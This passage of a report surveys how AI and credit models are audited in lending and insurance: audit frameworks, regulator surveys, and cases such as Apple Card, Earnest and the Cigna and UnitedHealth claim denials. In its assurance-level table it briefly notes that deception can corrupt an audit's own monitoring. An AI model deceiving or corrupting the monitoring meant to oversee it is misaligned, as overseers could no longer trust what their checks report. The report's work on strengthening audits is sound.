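5. **Reflection.** Auditors and engineers agree on a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors collect the documents in a design history file and summarise it in a report.

Documents are often missing at the third stage of a SMACTR audit. Developers tend to regard documentation as slow and optional, according to Verma and colleagues. The auditors can make the product team write the missing documents, or the auditors can write them.

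A SMACTR audit goes further than internal audit at most banks, which seldom tests the model itself. Model validators already do much of the testing, but they look mainly for ways the model could lose the bank money, whereas a SMACTR team first considers the people the system could harm.

The framework's weakness is that it judges a company's system against the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues ask how close two groups' results must be for an auditor to accept them, but leave the answer to future standards. A lender could find an impact ratio of 0.75, record it carefully and launch anyway. Raji and colleagues also concede that internal auditors share the company's interests, and they see internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

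*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing down the conditions a system is designed for, which could give a lender's auditors a firmer basis for their checks. For example, a car lender might specify applicants with at least two years of US credit history. The auditors could then check whether the system warns staff, or declines to give an estimate, when an applicant falls outside that description.

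### An outside audit against published criteria

Lam and colleagues modelled their "criterion audit" on the audit of company accounts. An independent, trained auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of criteria derived from a law or standard. The company submits evidence, and the auditor forms a first opinion before checking that the evidence is genuine. A public report gives the result for each criterion and an overall opinion, and a certificate records whether the system passed.

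One proposed framework sets out 14 criteria for audits under New York City's law on hiring software, which requires a bias audit but prescribes little beyond impact ratios. Eight criteria concern the statistics. For example, the company has to justify its definition of "selected", which could mean that a candidate got an interview or got the job. Three require the company to put someone in charge of the risk of disparate impact, define that person's duties and show that the person has carried them out. The last three require an assessment of the risks of bias.

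The extra criteria exist because a correct calculation can measure the wrong thing. For example, if recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of search results, an impact ratio based on who passed the software's threshold would miss the effect of page order. An auditor who learns this from the company's risk assessment should tell whoever is checking the statistics.

A criterion audit can't be much better than the rule it checks against. New York's law requires a company to have an audit and publish a summary, but it doesn't require the software to pass. Vague wording also causes problems, as it did with the DNA software standard. Nor is there an agreed meaning of "pass". Auditors of company accounts choose among four defined types of opinion, including a refusal to give one, but AI auditors have no equivalent in general use, so two audit firms may use the same word to mean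 different things.

### When another company supplies the model

Both of these frameworks work best when one company controls the whole system, but a bank that builds a loan assistant on another company's language model controls only part of it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three audits, all done by independent outsiders.

A governance audit examines the developer's organisation, including its quality controls, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what. A model audit tests the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use. It covers at least performance, robustness to unusual inputs, truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract the training data. An application audit checks whether the finished product's purpose is legal and suits the model, then assesses the product's effects on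 people before and after launch.

Each audit supplies evidence for the others. If the model auditor reports that the model often misreads scanned tables, the application auditor can check how the bank handles scanned payslips. The bank sends its error logs to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer uses them. The benchmarks that Mökander and colleagues suggested in 2023 are now too easy for leading models, but the division of work between the audits doesn't depend on them.

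They assign checks for discrimination mainly to the application audit, because what counts as unlawful discrimination depends on the use and the country. A bank therefore can't rely on the developer's audit to show that its lending is fair.

Some of their other choices suit lending less well. They would make governance and model audits compulsory but application audits selective, although loan refusals come from the application. They also think application auditors often need only the system's outputs and public documents, but an auditor who has to explain a particular refusal would also need the bank's logs.

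The full governance report normally goes only to the developer's management, while regulators and customers such as the bank receive selected evidence. Application auditors publish at least a summary. If a bank builds its own tree ensemble, all three audits take place within one firm, and the framework adds little to a good validation except an outside auditor.

### Keeping an audit up to date

Most audits describe a system at one moment. Waltersdorfer and colleagues designed AuditMAI so that an auditor could ask the same questions repeatedly. The auditor chooses the questions, decides which records are needed to answer them, has software collect those records while the system runs, and then analyses and reports the results.

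The design is based on two projects outside finance. In one, a system extracted details from environmental permits, and its operators wanted to know how its average confidence in each type of detail changed over time. In the other, a system controlled access to health data, and an auditor could ask whether it had checked users' consent when it collected their data.

The car lender could count how often each week its software fills in an income it couldn't confirm. The lender handles about 385 applications a week, or 20,000 a year. If the software normally fills in four incomes a week and that rises to 31, the connection to the income-checking service has probably failed. An annual audit might not find this for months.

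AuditMAI has no threshold for passing an audit, and anyone with permission to ask questions can be the auditor, including the staff who run the system. It is best seen as a tool to use with the other frameworks. Auditors can use it to answer only the questions that someone thought of beforehand.

### How sure the auditor is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four assurance levels to show readers how far to trust an audit's conclusion. Without such a scale, two auditors can both truthfully report that they found no problem, even if one spent three weeks looking and the other a year. The scale is intended for the developers of the most advanced AI models. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

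| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of the model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Differences between the documents and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
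| 3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, internal communications about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and level 3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

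The scale would also work for banks and insurers. At level 1, an auditor relies largely on the company's own account of how it works. At level 2, the auditor checks that the model under test is the one in use and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. Readers of a lender's audit report would benefit from knowing which level of audit the auditor did.

Brundage and colleagues' warning about "abstraction errors" also applies to lenders. An auditor makes one by being right about part of a company but drawing the wrong conclusion about the whole. At the car lender, the auditor might test the main model while an older version handles applications from dealers. Someone might change the 6% limit a week after the audit without changing the model. Or a fraud filter and a credit model might each work well but together refuse nearly everyone who has recently moved house. Brundage and colleagues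 want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which for a lender could mean whenever it refits the model or changes the limit.

Much of the rest is specific to AI developers, and few lenders need an auditor to look for secret training runs or test computer chips for tampering. The prices are also disproportionately high for a small lender. For one that receives 20,000 applications a year, even a $300,000 audit comes to $15 per application, though a credit model with twenty inputs should cost far less to audit than a leading language model.

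### Certificates and professional frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its AI. An outside certifier checks that the organisation assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself, reviews the results and corrects problems. The organisation must consider each control on a list and justify any it leaves out. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year.

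The certificate covers the management system, not whether the model's decisions are right. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. The car lender could hold a certificate while approving women at 75% of the rate for men, if it had assessed the risk, decided how to treat it and kept the records. A certificate also has a stated scope, which may not include lending.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general standard for management system certifiers, which already bars them from consulting on the systems they certify. Certifiers must have auditors who understand both AI and management systems, and must allow enough audit time for each client's uses of AI. This should make certificates from different bodies easier to compare, but certification still doesn't test the model.

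The Institute of Internal Auditors' AI Auditing Framework, updated in 2024, is guidance and has no pass mark. It follows the institute's three-lines model, which separates the staff who run a system, the specialists who challenge them, and internal audit. An internal auditor at the car lender might ask whether the list of AI systems is complete and whether anyone acted on the validator's findings.

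The proposal closest to lending is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general framework for AI risk to financial firms. The US Treasury released it in February 2026, and the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry non-profit, maintains it. A firm answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and the result determines which of 230 control objectives apply, so a lender with one simple model faces fewer than a bank that uses AI throughout its business. The framework is voluntary and firms assess themselves, but an outside auditor could use the objectives as criteria instead of writing new ones for each client.

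### Two frameworks and one refusal

Suppose a lender's software couldn't confirm a woman's income and substituted a typical figure for her area. Her true income would have given an estimated risk of 5% instead of 9%, low enough for her to get the loan. Her refusal letter gives "insufficient income" as the main reason.

A SMACTR team would have a good chance of finding this before launch, because an engineer listing possible failures would probably think of an income check that doesn't respond. The team could switch the check off, rerun old applications and count how many approvals became refusals. It might then advise the lender to refer such cases to a person, but the lender could decide that referrals cost too much and accept the risk.

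A criterion audit would start from the law, and one criterion might be that each letter gives the true principal reasons, as Regulation B requires. The woman's letter should fail because the lender never established that her income was too low. The CFPB's sample letter has a separate entry for income the lender could not verify.

The auditor's sample still has to include such a letter. If 2% of refusals involve a substituted income, the chance that a random sample of $n$ letters includes at least one is $1 - 0.98^n$, or about 70% for 60 letters and 95% for 150. The auditor also has to notice the substitution. If the lender's own test only checks that the letter names the model's most important input, and that input was income, a letter citing income passes even though the income figure was substituted.

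If the lender failed an audit, it could still comply by correcting the letter. The next applicant would learn that the lender could not verify her income, which she could do something about, but the lender would still have refused her because of her neighbours' earnings.

Other faults at the same lender would divide the two frameworks differently.

| Fault | SMACTR, before launch | Criterion audit, after launch |
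|---|---|---|
| Engineers add the income substitution six months after launch | Too early to find it | Can find it in a sample of letters |
| The 6% limit is stricter than the lender needs | Can question it | Misses it unless a rule covers the limit |
| One group's approval rate is 75% of another's | Finds it, but the lender decides whether it matters | Fails the lender if the criteria include a threshold |
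| The model becomes less accurate as the economy changes | Too early to find it | Finds it only if accuracy is a criterion |

A lender could use both audits, and the SMACTR file would give the outside auditor much of the evidence. Neither audit includes reopening the woman's application, so someone would have to add that step.

### How much anyone has used these frameworks

The criterion audit has the clearest record of use. Lam and colleagues' firm, BABL AI, has used it for New York bias audits since 2022, which gives them both practical experience with the method and a commercial interest in it. Raji and colleagues illustrated SMACTR with an invented company and two invented clients. Waltersdorfer and colleagues had built a prototype of part of AuditMAI by 2024 and were still planning a full evaluation. Developers of advanced AI had taken part in early pilots at assurance level 1 by January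 2026.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) is a review of 58 documents, selected from 4,259, about AI audits that examined how a system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. About 66% of the 58 proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Only three of the 58 concerned finance.

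These proportions come from searches made in November 2024, mainly of academic databases, and Davis and colleagues excluded ISO standards. The proportions therefore don't describe AI auditing as a whole. Such searches would find researchers' proposals but miss banks' confidential audits.

They do cover the fault in the car-loan example, where the income check and the model might each pass a separate test and still fail together. Aviation regulators expect tests of the whole system for faults of this kind. Davis and colleagues found that AI auditors often test only the model. One document was presented as an audit of systems for diagnosing skin cancer but measured only how well the models classified images. Only six of the 58 documents assessed whether connected parts were compatible, and four assessed whether someone had clear authority over decisions.

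Limited access probably explains part of this. Only a quarter of the documents discussed the direct involvement of outside suppliers. Davis and colleagues cite an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, where reliance on outside partners for models and training data limited what the company and its auditors could examine. A bank that rents its model could have the same difficulty under any of these frameworks.

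## How banks and insurers check their models in practice

Outsiders rarely see how a bank checks its models. Validators write their reports for colleagues, and US law treats examination reports as confidential, so a bank can't publish one without its regulator's permission. Outsiders therefore can't count how many credit models validators have rejected, or how often examiners have found a bad one. The public evidence is indirect and consists of firms' survey answers, supervisors' summaries of what they saw, interviews with staff, and internal records that investigators or journalists obtained in a few disputes.

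### What firms report about themselves

The most detailed surveys are British. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers, to a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers. Three-quarters already used AI. Among those that used it or planned to within three years, 34% said they completely understood the AI in their operations and 46% said they only partly did, mainly because they knew less about models bought from suppliers than about their own.

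These figures are firms' ratings of their own understanding. A bank that has studied its models closely may answer "partial" because it knows what it can't explain, while a careless bank may answer "complete". The 46% is therefore weak evidence that firms don't understand their models.

Of the surveyed firms using AI, 88% monitored accuracy or similar measures, and 72% monitored whether models stayed robust and stable. Some 81% used at least one explanation method, 64% used SHAP, and more than half used three or more methods. Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often give conflicting explanations, and the survey does not show how firms choose between them.

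Checks for fairness were less common. About 34% of firms had AI-specific practices for data ethics, bias and fairness, and another 40% relied on general ones. That leaves roughly a quarter with neither, although some of these may have used AI only for internal tasks.

Of the firms using AI, 84% had someone accountable for their overall approach to it, but most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. These often included executives, developers and the business units using the models. An auditor who asked who was responsible for a 6% risk limit might therefore be given three different names.

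The Bank of England and the FCA published a successor, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives its main results.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that answered | 118 | 196, of which 105 answered in full |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that came from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
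| The same share among systems that firms rated highly material | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warned against reading too much into the changes, because the two surveys covered different firms and asked about different things.

Among the 105 firms that answered the 2026 survey in full, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leakage. Firms have little reason to understate their controls to their own regulators, so the true share that monitors properly is unlikely to be much higher.

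Generative AI made up 56% of the systems reported, and the largest group of systems was in operations and IT, so the finding doesn't mean that half of British lenders never check their credit models. A bank may check its loan model closely and its office assistant hardly at all. The survey also doesn't contradict the 88% from 2024, which came from a question about which measures firms used.

The results for third-party systems are more worrying. Only 24% of firms claimed in-depth knowledge of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a *Financial Times* report. Suppliers provided more than half of the systems that firms considered most important, so many firms must be relying on such assurances for these systems. About a third of respondents told the regulators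 that poor visibility into third-party systems was limiting their use of them.

Firms were cautious about what they let AI decide. DIGIT reports that 80% had deployed AI agents, but no more than 9% used them, or expected to within a year, for any one of several sensitive tasks, such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

Surveys in other countries provide more information about how many firms use AI than about how they check it. FINMA surveyed about 400 Swiss institutions in the winter of 2024–25 and found that around half were using AI or had started on their first applications. EIOPA reported in 2024 that half of Europe's non-life insurers and about a quarter of life insurers used AI. When the NAIC surveyed 93 US health insurers, 84% said they used AI and about nine in ten said they had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's own, though the British figures suggest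 that principles are easier to adopt than to put into practice.

The NAIC's evaluation tool might produce better evidence, because examiners can follow up on an insurer's answers. The pilot was due to run until September 2026, but it was meant to test the questions.

### What supervisors found when they looked

For *Beware the gap* (2024), Australia's financial conduct regulator, ASIC, examined 624 uses of AI, existing or in development, at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms, along with the policies meant to govern them. Only 12 of the 23 had AI policies that mentioned fairness or a similar concept. Ten had policies on telling customers about AI, and none had set up a specific way for customers to contest an AI-driven outcome.

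ASIC also found a firm that scored borrowers with a supplier's model and could not explain which variables affected the score. A lender in that position could not tell the woman in the car-loan case why she was refused, and its validator could not check whether the reasons made sense.

ASIC worried most that firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls. Its review covered 23 firms, too few to represent the whole industry, and describes 2023, before most of these firms used much generative AI. But ASIC read the firms' own policies, which are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers.

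The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed selected banks in 2024, and its findings were more favourable. The banks had set up committees to oversee AI, kept inventories of their systems and graded them by risk. They generally had independent staff validate the more important models before launch and used lighter reviews, often by other developers, for the rest. MAS wanted to spread good practice and published few numbers, so its paper shows that some large banks do these checks but not how many do them or how well they do them.

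In Britain, MPs on the Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. They wanted AI-specific stress tests and practical guidance from the FCA by the end of the year. The Bank replied that it was actively monitoring AI, and pointed to its coming survey and to the AI Consortium, a forum it had set up with the FCA to hear from practitioners. These are sensible ways to collect information, but they don't involve testing models.

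The FCA published a review of AI in retail finance in July, reported in Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). In October it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can try out systems with the regulator's help. The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and resilience to disruption, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

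*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. That fits the survey published a week later, in which nearly every firm had a policy but only half did monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement.

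The two hundred failings are of very different kinds. An out-of-date policy document and an unmonitored loan model would both count. Firms that volunteer to test their systems with a regulator are probably more careful than average, so this material could make the industry look better than it is.

In the United States, even the examiners' questions tend to become public through anonymous sources. Three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI, whether they use agents for cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). In Europe, supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The questions the sources described were about whether a bank would survive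 an attack or an AI agent it could not control, and none was about whether a model refuses the right people.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Its proposals could make later reviews easier to compare by giving supervisors in different countries a common list of practices to look for.

### What people inside the firms say

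Interviews can show why a firm does or doesn't check something. Evite and colleagues held their 20 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with executives, developers and regulators from several regions between April and November 2025. They found that once a system was accurate and compliant, speed and cost determined what was practical, and how easy the system was to understand affected whether staff would trust and use it.

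Business users typically want an explanation that helps them write a file note or answer a regulator's question. This creates a problem for auditors, because an explanation can do that well and still misdescribe the model, and the user can't easily tell. Cost and time limits can also make checking harder. For example, a bank that has to approve a payment in a fraction of a second may have no time to compute exact Shapley values and may settle for a rougher explanation or none.

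Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025), in *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services*, interviewed 15 people at European financial institutions, including AI executives and risk officers. They identified nine nontechnical obstacles to responsible AI, including unclear roles, old processes, tight budgets and difficulty balancing competing aims. Interviewees considered the risks of generative AI more urgent than those of older models, although those models still make most credit decisions.

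These two studies included 35 people in total, too few to show how common any problem is. They suggest that firms often know what a good check would involve but have trouble fitting it into the organisation.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the checks have real force. In late 2025 the Bank of England and the FCA held roundtables about what was slowing the adoption of AI. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) lists cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods among the causes. If validators simply approved models without scrutiny, nobody would complain that they caused delays. But the delays don't show that validators are finding faults. A validator might hold up a good model for months because the firm's test procedures don't suit it, and participants did call for updated expectations on testing.

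Guda and colleagues describe internal auditors who caught a lender's AI agents applying an outdated policy. Such cases rarely become public, because a firm gains little by announcing a fault it caught in time. Faults that checks miss are more likely to come out, through complaints and lawsuits, so the public record probably makes checks look less effective than they are.

### Apple Card: a lender that could explain its decisions

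In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained online that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status when it made these decisions.

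New York's Department of Financial Services published the findings of its investigation in March 2021. It had obtained Goldman Sachs's records and analysed decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Women and men with similar credit records had received similar results, and the department found no unlawful discrimination. For the customers who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments.

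The bank assessed each person separately, although many couples had assumed that sharing finances would give them equal credit limits. Someone who had mostly used a partner's credit cards as an authorised user could have much less credit history than the account holder.

This is the best public example of a lender passing a demanding outside check. The regulator had the data and the legal power to demand more, and the bank's records were good enough to reconstruct individual decisions. However, the result depends on the department's choice to compare people with similar credit records. Upstart's monitor deliberately made no adjustment for credit risk. If women had thinner credit records on average, the department's comparison would not show how much that lowered their credit limits overall.

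The department did criticise Goldman Sachs for its customer service and lack of transparency. Customers could not get a clear explanation of their credit limits or a quick appeal, and some concluded that the bank was discriminating. The bank already had the reasons for its decisions, so explaining them better in its letters might have prevented much of the dispute.

The department closed its investigation without bringing a discrimination case. Its favorable findings covered only lending decisions. In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million in total, mainly over their handling of disputed transactions. In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase agreed to take over the card. Once it uses its own models to assess new applicants, the 2021 findings will not apply to those decisions.

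### Earnest: a lender accused of not testing

The Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. The main allegation was that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for disparate impact or taken other reasonable steps to reduce the risk of discrimination.

One of the model's inputs was the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, the share of its former students who default on federal loans within a few years. An applicant with a perfect record could lose points because other students had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. Comparing the model's results with and without the input would have shown any such effect.

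Other allegations concerned the people and rules around the model. Earnest allegedly refused some applicants automatically because of their immigration status. It allegedly trained models partly on earlier decisions by human underwriters, who had wide discretion, and let staff depart from the model without adequate written rules. It also allegedly sent refusal letters that did not give the true reasons. An audit of the model's accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of this.

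Earnest settled without admitting the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The case is therefore better evidence of what the attorney general's office believed it had found in the company's records than of how many people were harmed. The settlement requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its models, test them for unfair outcomes, maintain written policies and report to the attorney general. Most of these duties are ordinary model governance, which suggests that the alleged gaps were basic.

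### Health insurers and the doctor who signs the denial

Insurers that use software to assess claims usually say that a qualified person makes the final decision. Two disputes in the United States are about whether this was true in practice.

The first concerns a Cigna system called PxDx, which checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those that justify the test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system sends the claim to a doctor to deny. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, using internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds.

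No one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors approved the software's decisions without reviewing them. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology that did not use AI and that it sped up payment for routine claims. It also said that the software was used only after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But a denied claim can still leave a patient with the bill for a test already done, and whether the software counts as AI has no bearing on whether a doctor looked at the claim.

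Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, including the argument that their insurance plans had promised a decision by a medical director. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

The second dispute is about nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long an older patient would need care after leaving hospital. Families of patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had cut off payment when the predicted time ran out, overruling patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helped staff and families plan care, and that doctors, not the tool, made coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

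The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Employees with such a target might study every file carefully and still have almost no freedom to disagree with the tool, even if the target applied only to the average of all their cases.

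The families also alleged that the tool was wrong 90% of the time, because insurers or judges reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed. The figure does not support that conclusion because, according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 99,800 denials could have had a much lower error rate. The low number of appeals is still a serious problem for UnitedHealth's defence, because it means almost nobody outside the company checked the denials.

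A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024, based on documents from the company, that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process in those years, but the increase alone doesn't prove that automation caused more denials. In February 2025 the judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. As in the Cigna case, the ruling did not decide the disputed facts.

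An auditor with access to an insurer's logs could learn much about whether reviewers check the software's recommendations with fairly little effort. The logs should record how long reviewers had each file open and how often they overruled the software. The auditor could then add some files with plainly wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches none isn't providing a safeguard. The same test would work for loan officers who confirm a credit model's refusals.

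### Relying on banks' own auditors

US bank supervisors have begun to leave more of the checking to the banks. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision and regulation staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. That month it also told its examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank had fixed a problem, as long as the audit unit was satisfactory. Examiners had often repeated the auditors' work.

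The policy makes some sense. Internal auditors are in the bank all year and know its systems, while an examiner might review a particular model once in several years. Repeating a competent auditor's test takes time the examiner could spend on something nobody has tested. Supervisors can still examine models themselves, and they still judge the quality of the audit unit.

Xiao (2026) reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers worry auditors are becoming a substitute for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. Suppose an examiner tells a car lender to fix its income check. Previously, the examiner would repeat the test, so an internal auditor who signed off too easily risked embarrassment. If the auditor's signature is enough to close the matter, executives have a new reason to press for it. The auditor reports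 to the board, which gives some protection, but the board also wants the matter closed.

Internal auditors may not be ready for the extra work either. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that about 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. The figure is not specific to banks, and an assessment could be anything from reading a policy to rerunning a model. To confirm that a bank has fixed a faulty credit model, internal auditors would need some of the validators' skills or would have to rely on the validators' conclusions.

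Less than a month after Xiao's article, SR 26-2 dropped the old list of internal audit tasks. Examiners are relying more on internal auditors just as the written expectations for those auditors' work on models have become vaguer. A bank with a strong audit unit will probably carry on much as before. At a bank with a weak one, the main safeguard is now the examiner's rating of the audit unit. Because that rating is confidential, customers and investors cannot tell whether a bank's audit unit is strong or weak.

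## What published audits contain

Banks' checks on their models are mostly confidential, and the Upstart monitorship is a rare public example of an outside audit of a lending model. Most evidence on what audits contain therefore comes from other fields, where laws or court cases have made the documents public. New York City requires employers to post audits of their hiring software. American crime laboratories test DNA software before they use it, and their reports are often used in criminal trials. The EU requires the largest online platforms to publish reports by outside auditors. Researchers in all three fields have compared the documents with the rules that apply to them.

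### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", which include software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

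The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a CV 30% each, needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same software and gives the interview 40% and the score 30% does not.

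The auditor must calculate the share of candidates the software selects within each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its impact ratio. If the software produces scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

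An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a disparity among the people an employer selects. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median on an online test, the impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The audit doesn't have to include the second figure. An auditor of the car lender could avoid this problem by testing at the lender's actual limit of 6%.

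Most readers judge the results by the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below four-fifths can be lawful if the employer has a good justification, and a ratio above it doesn't rule out discrimination.

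Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The drafters relied on publicity, so that job seekers could avoid employers with bad results and employers would want better software. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

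### Employers that published nothing

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Some may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted a report that the students didn't find. Others may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

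Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for one continuing violation, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.60 could help someone bring such a case. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing them, so the results in public audits are probably better than those across all audits.

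Lenders have less room to avoid scrutiny in this way. A bank can argue about whether something counts as a model under SR 26-2, but an examiner can ask to see the bank's systems and disagree. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons regardless of how much weight they give to software. The closest parallel is an AI system that an insurer says only advises staff. The insurer usually holds the evidence of whether that is true.

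### What the auditors experienced

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, including people who carried out these audits. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition.

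Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law applies to employers, but the software's vendor often holds the records, and some vendors refused to release them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be fairly aggressive with a vendor. The same auditor said the city gave almost no guidance on which records to use, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results".

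Some clients had no data on race or sex and argued that their software therefore couldn't be biased. The rules forbid auditors to infer these characteristics, but interviewees said some auditors still guessed them from names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the American population is. If the client made the same assumption about the people it selected, the impact ratio would be 1.00 regardless of what the software did.

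The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought an independent auditor must not give advice, while others sold advice alongside the audit. In a few early audits, the auditors worked in another department of the same employer, and the employer considered that independent enough.

The law had some benefits. One auditor said the work led clients to document their systems and to discuss responsible use of AI for the first time. Groves and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the law has fallen far short of protecting applicants. They interviewed people who worked within the system, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are.

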